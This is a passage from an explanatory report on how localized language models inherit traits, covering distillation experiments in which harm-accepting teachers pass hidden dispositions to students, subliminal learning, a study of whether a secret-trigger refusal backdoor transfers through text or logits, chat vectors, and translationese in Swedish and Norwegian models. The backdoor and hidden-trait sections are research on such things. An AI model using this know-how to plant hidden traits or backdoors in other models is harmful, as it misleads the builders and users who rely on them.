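Tang and Yen looked for the signal by giving both Qwen teachers the same partial answer and comparing their top predictions for the next token. They call a token a divergence token if it was the top prediction of the teacher that wrote it but not of the other teacher. About 2% of tokens met this definition. The most frequent were function words, punctuation and formatting marks, and none of the forty most common for either teacher related to harm or safety. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and never in the other teacher's.

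They then trained new students with the divergence tokens left out of the loss, so the students still read these tokens but did not learn to produce them. The gap fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out an equal number of randomly chosen tokens instead gave gaps of 27.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 26.1 for Granite. Accuracy on science questions barely changed.

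The Granite result is more convincing than the Qwen2.5-7B result. Each masked student comes from a single training run, and Qwen's unmasked gap varied between 18.7 and 27.7 across seeds, so its masked gap of 19.6 is within the range that changing the seed alone produced. Granite's masked gap of 9.5 is well below its lowest unmasked gap, 16.7.

Paraphrasing the answers did not remove the effect. Before any distillation, each of the three student models paraphrased the Qwen teachers' answers, and the researchers trained students on the paraphrases. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher was still the more harm-avoiding one. After rewriting by Qwen2.5-7B, nearly two thirds of the words taken from divergence positions were divergence tokens again in the new text.

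The rewriter also had its own influence. Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance fell by 14.5 points when it learned from the original teacher's answers as rewritten by Ministral, and rose by 18.6 points when Granite had rewritten them. Tang and Yen did not test translation, which replaces every word and might destroy more of the original signal. But a language model that translates a dataset also rewrites it, and could leave traces of its own disposition in the same way.

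### Attempts to undo it

Tang and Yen also tried to correct the students after distillation. Preference optimization on 5,000 general safety pairs made all of them more harm-avoiding and better at declining harmful requests. But students of the harm-accepting teacher still trailed those of the original teacher, by 12.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B (down from 14.6) and 7.0 for Granite (down from 16.6). Preference pairs written to resemble ManagerBench did not close the gap either.

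Ordinary instruction tuning on 5,000 answers from the same safety collection made the students less safe. Harm avoidance fell below 8% in every student, and each complied with at least 60% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

Mixing teachers worked better. When the original teacher supplied half of the answers, Qwen2.5-7B was statistically indistinguishable from a student trained on that teacher alone. Granite reached the same result only when the original teacher supplied three quarters of the answers.

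A teacher's habits still pass to the student when the student writes its own answers. In an on-policy version of the experiment, the teachers only scored what the students wrote, token by token. Students scored by the harm-accepting teacher were still less harm-avoiding than those scored by the harm-avoiding teacher, at 28.4% against 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 33.4% against 42.5% for Granite. AI Singapore used this kind of training for its latest SEA-LION models.

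### Subliminal learning

*Imprinting* builds on research into subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student on the numbers alone. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes said "cat" or made a pun about purring. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in Qwen2.5-7B.

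The same paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Tang and Yen trained all their students with LoRA, so their findings may not fully apply to localized models whose builders tune every parameter.

Subliminal learning is much stronger when the teacher and student are related models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write a million number sequences under instructions to love cats, then trained two students on them. The student that was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The other student, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, named it in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

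*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that a student picks up a teacher's trait by learning a steering vector, a direction that pushes a model's behavior toward a trait when added to its internal activations. On this account, the trait slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and the easiest way for the student to reproduce those changes is to learn the matching vector.

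That works only if the vector has a similar effect on the student's predictions. The researchers tested this with two versions of OLMo 3, one an ordinary assistant and the other trained to reason at length. Each version's vectors made the other's trait-influenced text easier to predict, even when the text consisted of numbers. Vectors from unrelated model families did not consistently help.

Traits appear to pass between model families more easily through natural language than through numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites two earlier studies with that finding, and Tang and Yen's results for Granite agree. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), preferences for particular animals and plants passed from a Qwen teacher to a Gemma student more weakly and erratically than between related models, but the transfer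 grew stronger with more data. An assigned identity also passed between the two families, even after the researchers had removed every mention of the name.

Harmful tendencies follow a similar pattern. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) kept a misaligned teacher fixed and varied which model generated the harmless-looking training data. Transfer was strongest when the data came from the teacher's own model family, but was still substantial when the data came from another family.

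Miranda and colleagues attribute the advantage of a teacher from the student's own family to similar architecture and a shared way of dividing text into tokens. If the research on subliminal learning is right, the same pairing also makes hidden traits most likely to pass to the student. A Gemma-based model that learns from GPT-4 would be less likely to pick up GPT-4's hidden traits, but just as likely to pick up its visible style.

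### Traits that text carries and traits it does not

Not every trait passes from teacher to student through text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared two traits in the same set-up. They trained some teachers on a benchmark's questions to give them knowledge from it, and gave others a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a secret trigger but otherwise behave normally.

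Students from the same model families, Qwen and Gemma, either trained on the teacher's text (text-only distillation) or trained to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to its 1,000 most likely tokens at each position (logit distillation). The training data was either number sequences or answers to 3,000 ordinary questions from Dolly, and none of it paired the trigger with a refusal.

A teacher model trained on a benchmark passed knowledge of it to a student through the text it generated. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the smallest Qwen student rose from 50.0% to 57.3% after training on the teacher's Dolly answers, and to 56.3% after training on its number sequences. With a teacher that had not been trained on the benchmark, the same student scored 49.2% and 47.4%, so additional training alone does not explain the gain. The Gemma students barely improved, perhaps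 because they already scored well.

The paper also reports that text produced average gains of 3 to 5 points on GPQA, a harder science test. These gains are less persuasive because the students started at about 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, and most results come from a single training run.

The backdoor hardly passed to students through text. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of requests that contained the trigger, but across all triggers, students trained on text refused 1.7% of such requests, slightly less than the untrained models. With logit distillation on Dolly, the refusal rate reached 85.5% for one Gemma student.

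Mansurov and colleagues explain the contrast by where each trait affects the teacher's output. Benchmark training shifts the teacher's predictions slightly almost everywhere, so any text the teacher writes contains some evidence of that training. A backdoor changes the teacher's answers only when the trigger appears, so sampled answers to ordinary questions give the student no sign of it. The teacher's full probabilities, however, contain faint traces of the backdoor even when the trigger is absent.

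An ordinary refusal is also conditional, because it depends on the kind of request. Gudibande and colleagues' student models learned to decline as ChatGPT does, most likely because the posted conversations included requests that ChatGPT refused. This evidence suggests that a student will mostly not learn the teacher's refusals from a dataset with no borderline requests, though *LIMA* suggests that a few dozen such requests may be enough. Whether refusals learned in English carry over when the user writes in another language is a separate question.

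What a student inherits also depends on how much access its builders have to the teacher. Those who use GPT-4 work from the text it generates. With an open-weight teacher, they can also use its full probabilities for each token, which may pass on more of its skill and more of the behavior that its answers would not reveal.

### The route through weights

An assistant's habits can also reach a localized model without any instruction data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, took the parameters of Meta's assistant, Llama 2 chat, and subtracted those of the Llama 2 base model from them. They added the difference to a copy of the base model that had continued pretraining on local text:

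τ = θ_chat − θ_base

θ_new = θ_local + τ

Each θ is a list of billions of numbers, and the subtraction and addition go entry by entry. The difference τ, called the chat vector, contains the changes from Meta's instruction tuning and preference training. The models must have the same architecture and a common base, because otherwise the entries would not correspond.

Huang and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens, mostly Traditional Chinese text from Taiwan's news, schools and government. They also had GPT-4 write about 80,000 request-answer pairs in Traditional Chinese. The table compares four ways of turning the pretrained model into an assistant. GPT-4 graded helpfulness from 0 to 10, and GPT-3.5 judged how many answers to requests involving insults or crime were unsafe.

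| Starting model and method | Helpfulness | Unsafe, insults | Unsafe, crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, GPT-4 data | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% |
| Base model, chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Base model, GPT-4 data, then chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 chat, GPT-4 data | 6.46 | 13.0% | 14.5% |

The first and last rows are the most informative comparison because the two models differ only in whether they started from Meta's base model or its assistant. Both received the same Chinese pretraining text and the same GPT-4 answers. Starting from the assistant reduced unsafe answers about insults from 66% to 13%. The caution that Meta had trained into its assistant, mostly in English, persisted through both stages of training and carried over into Chinese. Someone who saw only the finished model might well have attributed that caution to GPT-4's data.

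The chat vector also passed on a tendency to answer in English. When Huang and colleagues added it to another Chinese version of LLaMA that had no instruction tuning, only 21% of the answers to safety questions were in Chinese. Halving the vector raised this to 99.9%, but the share of unsafe answers about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. Applying the half-strength vector after instruction tuning in Chinese kept the caution of Meta's chat model without its preference for English.

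These models were localized, unlike the students in *Imprinting* and *Selective Transfer*. But the researchers were measuring how well the method worked, so they did not trace any particular habit to its origin. They also relied almost entirely on automatic grading.

A builder can avoid inheriting habits from a model's chat version by starting from its base version. Kuulmets, Purason and colleagues (2024) did this in *Teaching Llama a New Language Through Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer* for Llammas, an Estonian assistant, so any chatbot habits it has cannot come from Meta's assistant. They continued pretraining the base version of Llama 2 7B on up to 5 billion tokens, with three quarters of the documents in Estonian. They then tuned it on English data and 52,006 Estonian examples written by GPT-3.5.

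A localized model's habits could also come from the English examples in its training data. After Kuulmets and colleagues added English conversations to the training data, Llammas could hold multi-turn conversations in Estonian, although none of its training conversations were in Estonian. They checked this by hand in only five conversations. Even so, a search for the source of a habit has to cover the training data in every language.

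### A comparison that would separate the routes

A builder could separate the influence of data from that of weights by training four versions of one localized model, all from the same base model after the same local pretraining. Two would also receive a chat vector from an existing assistant, and two would not. Within each pair, one version would train on native data and the other on a teacher's answers to the same requests. The builder would then count how often each version shows the habit. The table gives invented rates for one example habit, a stock opening in emails.

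| Starting weights | Instruction data | Emails with the stock opening |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Native | 5% |
| Base | Teacher-written | 45% |
| Base plus chat vector | Native | 20% |
| Base plus chat vector | Teacher-written | 50% |

Let H(w, d) be the rate for starting weights w, which are either B (base) or C (with the chat vector), and data d, which is either N (native) or T (teacher-written). The average effect of each route is then:

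Data effect = ½ {[H(B,T) − H(B,N)] + [H(C,T) − H(C,N)]} = ½ (40 + 30) = 35 points

Weights effect = ½ {[H(C,N) − H(B,N)] + [H(C,T) − H(B,T)]} = ½ (15 + 5) = 10 points

In this example, most of the habit comes from the data. The 5% in the first row must come from elsewhere, such as the pretraining text or native writers who have picked up the phrase from chatbots. Builders could start from an instruct version instead of using the chat vector, but Huang and colleagues' results show that the two are not interchangeable.

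The teacher and the source of the chat vector should have clearly different habits, or the two routes would produce the same behavior. The comparison also needs a second teacher that writes in a similar format but lacks the habit. Tang and Yen saw the need for this control in a pilot study, where they trained a teacher to agree or disagree with statements about personality and its harm acceptance rose sharply. Training in the same format on statements unrelated to personality or safety produced 68% of that rise when the models answered without reasoning first, so much of the apparent change in character was an effect of the format.

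A fifth version could test for hidden transfer. The builder would delete the stock opening from all the teacher's answers before training. If the student still used the opening more often than the version trained on native data, it would have learned the habit from something less visible than the phrase itself.

Each version would need several training runs, since in the seed tests for *Imprinting* a student's harm avoidance sometimes changed by 4 to 9 points between runs. The main expense would be paying native speakers to write several thousand good answers, not computing, since each of Tang and Yen's students took less than two hours to tune on a single GPU.

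## Unnatural phrasing learned from translated data

In a 1986 study of Swedish novels translated from English, Martin Gellerstam gave the name "translationese" to the traces that a source language leaves in otherwise grammatical text. For example, English often joins an adjective to an empty noun like "thing", as in "a silly thing happened". The literal translation, "en fånig sak hände", is grammatical, but Swedes usually prefer a pronoun, as in "något fånigt hände" ("something silly happened"). Translators tend to follow the English, so the noun construction is more common in translated Swedish than in original Swedish.

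| English | Literal Swedish | More idiomatic Swedish |
|---|---|---|
| I enjoy drawing | Jag njuter av att rita ("I take pleasure in drawing") | Jag tycker om att rita ("I like drawing") |
| We only have money for noodles | Vi har bara pengar till nudlar | Vi har bara råd med nudlar ("We can only afford noodles") |
| Let us take a look | Låt oss ta en titt | Kom så kollar vi ("Come, then we check") |
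| I am a translator | Jag är en översättare | Jag är översättare ("I am translator") |

A literal word choice is sometimes wrong. The Swedish term for "hidden costs" is "dolda kostnader", while "gömda kostnader" suggests that someone has physically hidden them.

Translationese includes more than traces of the source language. Mona Baker, another translation scholar, observed in 1993 that translated texts also tend to be simpler, more explicit and more conventional than original ones. Machine translations go further, with a smaller vocabulary and fewer word forms. Conventional text is easy for a language model to predict, which complicates attempts to measure translationese.

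### A test with pairs of sentences

Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly*, measured how instruction tuning on translated data affects Swedish models. The test uses minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ as little as possible, with one better than the other. A pair counts as correct if the better sentence is more predictable to the model.

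The measure is perplexity. For a sentence x with N tokens, it is

ppl(x) = exp(−(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Perplexity is the instruction-tuning loss averaged over a sentence's tokens and then exponentiated. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Lower values mean a more predictable sentence.

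The table works through one pair with invented probabilities, treating each word as a token.

| Sentence | Jag | tycker / njuter | om / av | att | rita | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jag tycker om att rita, before tuning | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 5.5 |
| Jag njuter av att rita, before tuning | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 10.0 |
| Jag tycker om att rita, after tuning | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 7.2 |
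| Jag njuter av att rita, after tuning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 6.3 |

Before tuning, the model gets the pair right because the idiomatic sentence has the lower perplexity. If the translated training answers use "njuter" wherever the English had "enjoy", tuning raises the probability of that verb and lowers that of "tycker". The model then gets the pair wrong, even though every other number stays the same.

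A model's accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and guessing would give 50%. The score only shows which of two ready-made sentences the model assigns a higher probability to, so it doesn't show which one the model would write in reply to a user.

### What happened to the Swedish models

Kunz took 967 translationese pairs from a 2022 book by Alexander Katourgi, which sets English-influenced Swedish beside the author's own more natural versions. The idiomatic versions are shorter, averaging 4.4 words against 5.1. This can distort the result even though perplexity is an average, because longer sentences often contain more function words, which are easy to predict. Kunz therefore relied mainly on pairs in which both sentences have the same number of tokens and annotators agreed that the idiomatic one was clearly better. This left 134 pairs for one model and 98 for the others, which tokenize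 text differently.

Another test covers 479 Swedish idioms, each paired with a version in which one word is wrong. For example, Swedes compare apples and pears, and the wrong version uses the English pairing of apples and oranges. In another idiom, someone who suspects trouble senses "owls in the bog", and the wrong version replaces the owls with rats. For comparison, Kunz also tested ordinary correctness, using errors from learners' essays and sentences in which a program had deleted a word or swapped two neighboring ones.

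The largest model was AI Sweden's version of Llama 3 8B. AI Sweden had trained it further on Scandinavian text, then tuned it on GPT-3.5's Swedish translation of OpenHermes 2.5, an English instruction set. Kunz trained two much smaller models with 135 million parameters each. One was trained only on Swedish text, while the other started from an English model. Kunz then instruction-tuned both on about 457,000 conversations translated by Google's Gemma, which was asked to make the Swedish as natural and idiomatic as possible.

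The table gives accuracy in percent before and after instruction tuning.

| Test | 135M, Swedish only | 135M, from English | AI Sweden Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translationese, filtered | 58.2 → 50.0 | 69.4 → 50.0 | 82.1 → 59.7 |
| Translationese, all pairs | 46.9 → 36.9 | 47.4 → 34.3 | 48.9 → 35.4 |
| Idioms | 63.2 → 48.5 | 81.8 → 68.4 | 94.1 → 88.9 |
| Idioms without an English or German equivalent | 62.0 → 40.0 | 77.0 → 59.0 | 92.0 → 84.0 |
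| Learners' errors in word choice | 77.2 → 72.6 | 85.6 → 80.6 | 90.2 → 87.5 |
| Deleted or swapped words | 90.0 → 86.4 | 95.8 → 93.9 | 98.6 → 98.2 |

The Llama model kept its grammar almost intact but lost much of its preference for idiomatic phrasing. Because a small drop from a score near 100% can mean a large relative increase in errors, error rates are also worth comparing. They put the categories in the same order as the scores do, with errors rising by about 30% on the deleted and swapped words, nearly doubling on idioms, and more than doubling on the filtered translationese pairs.

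The Llama model had also taken longest to learn idiomatic phrasing. During its training on Scandinavian text, it came close to its final score on the translationese pairs later than on any other test. The small models' phrasing became less natural early in instruction tuning, so using fewer translated examples may not be enough to prevent the loss.

### Whether translation is to blame

Kunz did not tune any of the models on native Swedish instruction data, so something else about instruction tuning might have caused part of the fall.

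The Llama result is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the test was small. The model fell from 110 correct pairs out of 134 to 80. On the full set, which is larger but affected by differences in sentence length, it fell from 473 out of 967 to 342. The change is more informative than the exact scores, which depend on how the sentences are matched. When Kunz matched them by number of words instead of tokens, 285 pairs remained and the untuned Llama model scored 61% instead of 82%. All the pairs also reflect one author's taste, though the annotators' check removed the most debatable ones from the filtered set.

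Formality is a more serious rival explanation, which Kunz also raises. Idioms and many of the book's natural alternatives are more common in speech than in writing, and instruction data consists largely of structured, technical answers. Tuning a model on formal Swedish by native writers might also lower the probability it assigns to "Kom så kollar vi".

A second Swedish study, *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026), compares more models. It collected 600 English subtitle lines that a small translation system, OPUS-MT, had translated unnaturally or wrongly, and a native speaker wrote a better Swedish version of each. When a film character comforts someone with "poor little thing", the system used "sak", a word for objects, where a Swede would say "din stackare". The researchers tested base models and their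 assistant versions on these lines and on the pairs from Katourgi's book. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model assigned the more natural sentence a higher probability.

| Model | Book pairs, base | Book pairs, assistant | Subtitles, base | Subtitles, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Sweden Llama 8B | 81.3 | 59.0 | 56.7 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.7 | 59.0 | 47.8 | 49.8 |
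| EuroLLM 9B | 61.3 | 65.4 | 49.7 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.4 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 46.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.9 | 56.3 | 52.5 | 54.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.1 | 59.9 | 55.3 | 58.3 |

On the book pairs, Google's own assistant versions of Gemma also scored 11 to 12 points lower than the base models. Google has not released Gemma's instruction data, so it could include translated Swedish, but there is no evidence that it does. EuroLLM 9B improved, although its builders used some translated pairs. So a lower score on this test is not a reliable sign that a model learned from translations.

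AI Sweden's model still lost about twice as much as the Gemma models, but it also started from a higher score. Further training on Scandinavian text had raised its score from the original Llama 3's 57% to 81%, and instruction tuning removed nearly all of that gain. All eight assistants, including two smaller models not shown in the table, ended up between 49% and 65%, regardless of their starting scores.

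The subtitle results weaken the case further. AI Sweden's model fell by only 3.8 points, or 23 lines out of 600, which could be chance, and six of the eight assistants did slightly better than their base models. The subtitles are mostly spoken dialogue, so if formal training data were the main cause, scores should have dropped here as well. But this test is harder to interpret, because the two versions of a line can differ in length and some of the machine translations are mistranslations, such as calling a "dope watch" a drug watch. An assistant may have become better at spotting those errors without becoming better at idiomatic Swedish.

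Chen and colleagues built the kind of data a better control would need by machine-translating native Russian and Chinese instruction pairs into English and back. The resulting pairs keep the original subjects and tasks but have traces of translation. Models tuned on them did better than models tuned on data translated once from English, which suggests that translated wording did less damage than missing local knowledge. However, the researchers compared task scores, not phrasing. To separate the effects of translation and formality, researchers could tune one Swedish model on native pairs and another on the same pairs translated into English and back, then run Kunz's test on both.

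### Experiments that changed only the translation

A Norwegian experiment comes closer to that control. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) translated one English instruction set with five systems, tuned the same Norwegian model on each version, and rated the results with an automatic fluency scorer. The model tuned on translations from the largest system, Tower-Plus, scored 85.7%, while the one tuned on translations from a small OPUS system scored 68.2%.

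The subjects and formality of the English originals cannot explain that gap, since all five models learned from the same originals. Translation quality clearly affects how fluently the tuned model writes, but translationese may not account for the whole gap, because weak translation systems also make ordinary mistakes.

Another experiment changed the wording more selectively. *Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the Bactrian-X team) examined why language models used for translation, rather than as general assistants, still translate so literally after training on vast amounts of natural text.

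Three professional translators marked unnatural passages in 2,700 documents translated from English into Chinese or from German into English. A document counted as notably unnatural if these passages made up more than a fifth of its length, as they did in 45% of the Chinese translations and 51% of the English ones. Asking GPT-4 for a natural style did not reliably help, but having it revise its own translation reduced the share of notably unnatural documents from 43% to 25%. GPT-4 could evidently write more natural text than it produced when asked to translate.

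The translators then examined a sample of the training data for ALMA, a family of translation models. By the same standard, 40% of the English–Chinese examples and 34% of the German–English ones were notably unnatural. These examples were reference translations, which a model learns to reproduce during training.

To test whether those answers were responsible, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three versions of the same data:

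- the original reference translations;
- new translations that GPT-4 wrote directly from the source text;
- the original translations after GPT-4 had polished them.

The translators then ranked the outputs of the three Llama models, with 1 as the best rank. The model trained on polished text averaged 1.4 in Chinese and 1.7 in English. The model trained on the originals averaged 2.3 in both languages, and the one trained on GPT-4's direct translations did little better, at 2.2 and 2.0. Polishing did not lower scores on an automatic measure of translation accuracy. In one case, the model trained on the originals wrote that some guitar amplifiers "wait with an authenticity", a literal reading of a German verb. After polishing, the amplifiers "deliver a level of authenticity".

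Only the wording of the answers differed in this experiment, since the starting weights and the source texts were the same. That makes it much better evidence that literal training answers cause literal output than Kunz's comparison of models before and after tuning. The direct GPT-4 translations also provide a control, showing that the improvement did not come simply from training on GPT-4's prose. The experiment leaves open how strong the effect is in an assistant, because an assistant answering a Swedish question doesn't have to stay close to a source sentence as a translator does.

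Polishing the training data also helped more than having GPT-4 polish the finished translations, at least as measured by perplexity. In a further test, polished training data lowered perplexity for translations from English into Icelandic, Czech, German and Russian. For a localized assistant, the equivalent would be having a strong model revise the translated answers before instruction tuning. That model could introduce its own habits, as the rewriting experiments in *Imprinting* suggest.

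Showing models the English sentence seems to be part of the problem. When Kunz and colleagues asked models to translate a subtitle line and included the English, the models shifted further toward the literal version. AI Sweden's base model assigned the human version a higher probability for 57% of lines without the English but only 43% with it. Adding earlier lines of dialogue reversed part of this drop.

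Li and colleagues also tried removing the training translations with the highest perplexity, a remedy that takes fewer resources. Removing a fifth of the data improved both naturalness and accuracy. Removing up to two fifths still made the output more natural, but removing too much hurt both naturalness and accuracy.

Developers of Swedish assistants should be careful about copying this filter. In the Chinese and English translations, more unnatural text tended to have higher perplexity, but in Swedish, models often assign lower perplexity to the translationese version of a sentence than to the idiomatic one. The difference probably depends on what is wrong with the text, since clumsy word order raises perplexity while flat, conventional phrasing that follows English does not. Filtering Swedish answers by perplexity could therefore remove some of the most idiomatic examples along with the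 awkward translations.

### Translated text in pretraining

Translated text is also common in pretraining data. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, examined what models learn from it and whether the source language matters. Kunz trained small models (125 million parameters) on English text that Gemma 3 27B had translated from 24 languages, and compared them with models trained on text originally in English. Training data is usually translated out of English, but translating into English let Kunz use well-established English tests.

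With a gigabyte of training text, the model trained on original English got 75% to 76% of grammar pairs right. The best model trained on translations got 74% with text translated from Swedish, and another got 69% with text translated from Javanese. Models did better on grammar when the source language's syntax resembled that of English (a correlation of 0.61). The quality of Gemma's translations from a language made no clear difference to grammar, but it strongly predicted how well the model performed on ordinary English text.

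The "dialects" in the title are the recognizable traces that different source languages leave. A model trained on translations from one language predicted translations from a similar language somewhat better than translations from a distant one. The correlation was weak (about −0.25) but appeared with both amounts of training data that Kunz tried. The collections also differ in subject matter, and Kunz did not separate that from the influence of the source language.

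Most localized models learn from text translated out of English, so the source language stays the same and the target varies. If similarity between the two languages also matters when the target varies, Swedish should be one of the easier cases, because it is closely related to English and has good translation systems. A Tamil or Korean model might lose more than Kunz's Swedish models did. Very small models trained entirely on translations are not a good guide to how much more, though, because the 8-billion-parameter model in the instruction-tuning study kept its grammar far better than the small ones.

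Large amounts of translated text can still make a model more capable. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. In the five languages they compared, models with about 2 billion parameters scored roughly 15% higher on standard benchmarks when trained on the translations than on the same amount of native web text. Part of that advantage may come from the quality of the English originals, because the native text came from a different collection with different filtering.

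But models trained on native text did better on Norwegian tests of idioms and local knowledge, in both written forms of the language. A developer who looked only at standard benchmarks would have chosen the translations and missed their weakness on idioms and local knowledge.

### What readers and automatic judges notice

The best direct evidence on whether the shift in probabilities changes what users read again comes from Norway, where five native speakers compared answers for fluency alone. They preferred a model that had never trained on translated answers over one that had, by 67.5% to 32.5%, counting ties as half a win for each. They judged about a third of the pairs equally fluent, and most of the remaining difference came from occasional traces of translationese. Readers can therefore notice the effect of training on translations from one of the best systems available, but not in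 every answer.

Readers may notice unnatural phrasing more in languages that translation systems handle poorly. *InstructLR* (2025) describes a method for building instruction data for Zarma, Bambara and Fulfulde, three West African languages. Native speakers preferred the answers of a Llama model tuned on this data to those of a machine-translation baseline in 78% to 84% of comparisons. However, they judged which answer was better overall, so these percentages reflect correctness and relevance as well as naturalness.

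Each Norwegian annotator needed 15 to 20 hours to rate 300 pairs, so developers often ask a language model to judge the answers instead. But that model may have learned from translated text too.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested this in 30 languages. They took human-written answers and made an unnatural copy of each by translating it into another language and back. A judge such as GPT-4o then saw both versions twice, in opposite orders, so that a habit of favoring whichever came first would not affect the score. The measure of bias is:

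Bias = (pairs where the judge chose the machine version both times) / (pairs where the judge made the same choice both times)

If a judge is consistent on 150 of 200 pairs and wrongly chooses the machine version over the human one in 60 of those 150, its bias is 60/150, or 0.4. GPT-4o's bias was small in languages with plenty of text and much larger in languages with little, so judges are least reliable where builders have the fewest native speakers to check them.

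Zhang and colleagues link the bias to two properties of the machine version, which tends to be closer to English in the judge's internal activations and easier to predict from an English translation. These correlations do not prove the cause. Another weakness is that the main test uses Belebele, a reading benchmark that exists in many languages through translation, so its human-written text may already contain some translationese. The researchers also found the bias on two other collections, including Aya, and reduced it by training a judge to keep those two properties separate from its assessment of quality.

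If an LLM judge misses translationese, translated training data can look harmless. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and Cohere's Command R+ rate answers from models tuned on native and on translated data. On questions written by native speakers, neither judge's ratings showed an advantage for native data. The answers may have been equally natural, or the judges may have missed the difference. Chen and colleagues asked them for a single overall score, and point out that the judges themselves may have learned from translated instruction data.

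*MultiSynt/MT* uses a judge specifically instructed to assess fluency. The judge correctly ranked models by the quality of the translation system that produced their training text, which multiple-choice benchmarks failed to do. But it did not find these models less fluent than models trained on native text, even though the Norwegian tests showed a weaker command of idioms. Fluent text can still lack idioms, so both results may be right.

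Researchers can also measure unnatural phrasing without relying on a judge's opinion. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* (2024) compares the vocabulary and grammatical structures in a collection of a model's answers with those in human writing, in English, French and Chinese. This can reveal that a model overuses a construction even when each sentence containing it is acceptable, which is the kind of pattern Gellerstam described. Because the comparison covers the whole collection, it doesn't identify which sentences to fix.

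For Norwegian, Samuel and colleagues trained a scorer to detect unnatural text. Its training pairs included learners' sentences with their corrections, and original Norwegian sentences with versions translated into English and back. Where the human annotators had a clear preference, the scorer matched it 85.5% of the time. Individual annotators agreed with the group's preference 83.2% of the time, so even native speakers often differ about which of two sentences sounds more natural.

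## Tasks and facts that do not survive translation

A translated example can be idiomatic and still teach a model the wrong thing, in ways that better wording cannot fix. The answer may no longer fulfill the request, or the two may match but describe life in another country.

### Answers that no longer fit

Sant and colleagues built EuroAlpaca, their adaptation of Alpaca, mainly to repair examples whose answers no longer fit after translation. In one English exercise, the model must correct the grammar of "You was late to the party" to "You were late to the party". In a direct French translation, both sentences become "Tu étais en retard à la fête", because the translation system keeps the meaning but drops the mistake. The answer is now a copy of the sentence to be corrected. Training rewards the model for producing that copy, so enough of these pairs could teach it to return faulty French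 unchanged. A valid French version needs a French mistake, such as "Tu était en retard", where the verb has the wrong ending.

Rhyming tasks fail in translation because they depend on sound. An English example lists "bat", "rat" and "hat" as rhymes for "cat". In German these become "Fledermaus", "Ratte" and "Hut", none of which rhymes with "Katze". The EuroAlpaca version changes the word to "Haus" and gives "Maus", "Applaus" and "hinaus" as rhymes.

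Translation also changes word counts. For example, a request might ask for a sentence of exactly ten words, with the answer "The cat sleeps on the warm chair near the window." Polish has no articles, so the natural translation, "Kot śpi na ciepłym krześle przy oknie", has seven words. A model trained on the translated pair learns that a seven-word sentence satisfies a request for exactly ten words.

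Other examples from Sant and colleagues fail for different reasons.

| Language | Request | Answer after direct translation | Repaired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | A five-letter word that starts with d and ends with s | Vestido ("dress") | Dosis ("dose") |
| Czech | "He is happy" in Latin | Je šťastný (Czech) | Is laetus est |
| Albanian | A database query in SQL | A query with Albanian commands, which no database can run | The original query |
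| Italian | A phrase whose initials match the eight planets | Mia Madre Molto Entusiasta Ha Appena Servito Nachos | Mia Vecchia Terra Mi Guarda Sempre Un Nuvolone |

### Correct answers about another country

In a constructed example, a user smells gas at home and asks what to do. The English answer is to leave the house without touching any switches and call 911 from outside. A flawless Polish translation would keep 911, but the emergency number in Poland is 112. A check that compares the answer with the request would miss the error because the translation still answers the question.

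Requests can also depend on another country's customs. *The Art of Asking* (Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request about Thanksgiving dishes. Replacing "Thanksgiving" with "Erntedankfest", the German harvest festival, produces a more German menu, and a fuller adaptation changes the request to one about Christmas in Germany.

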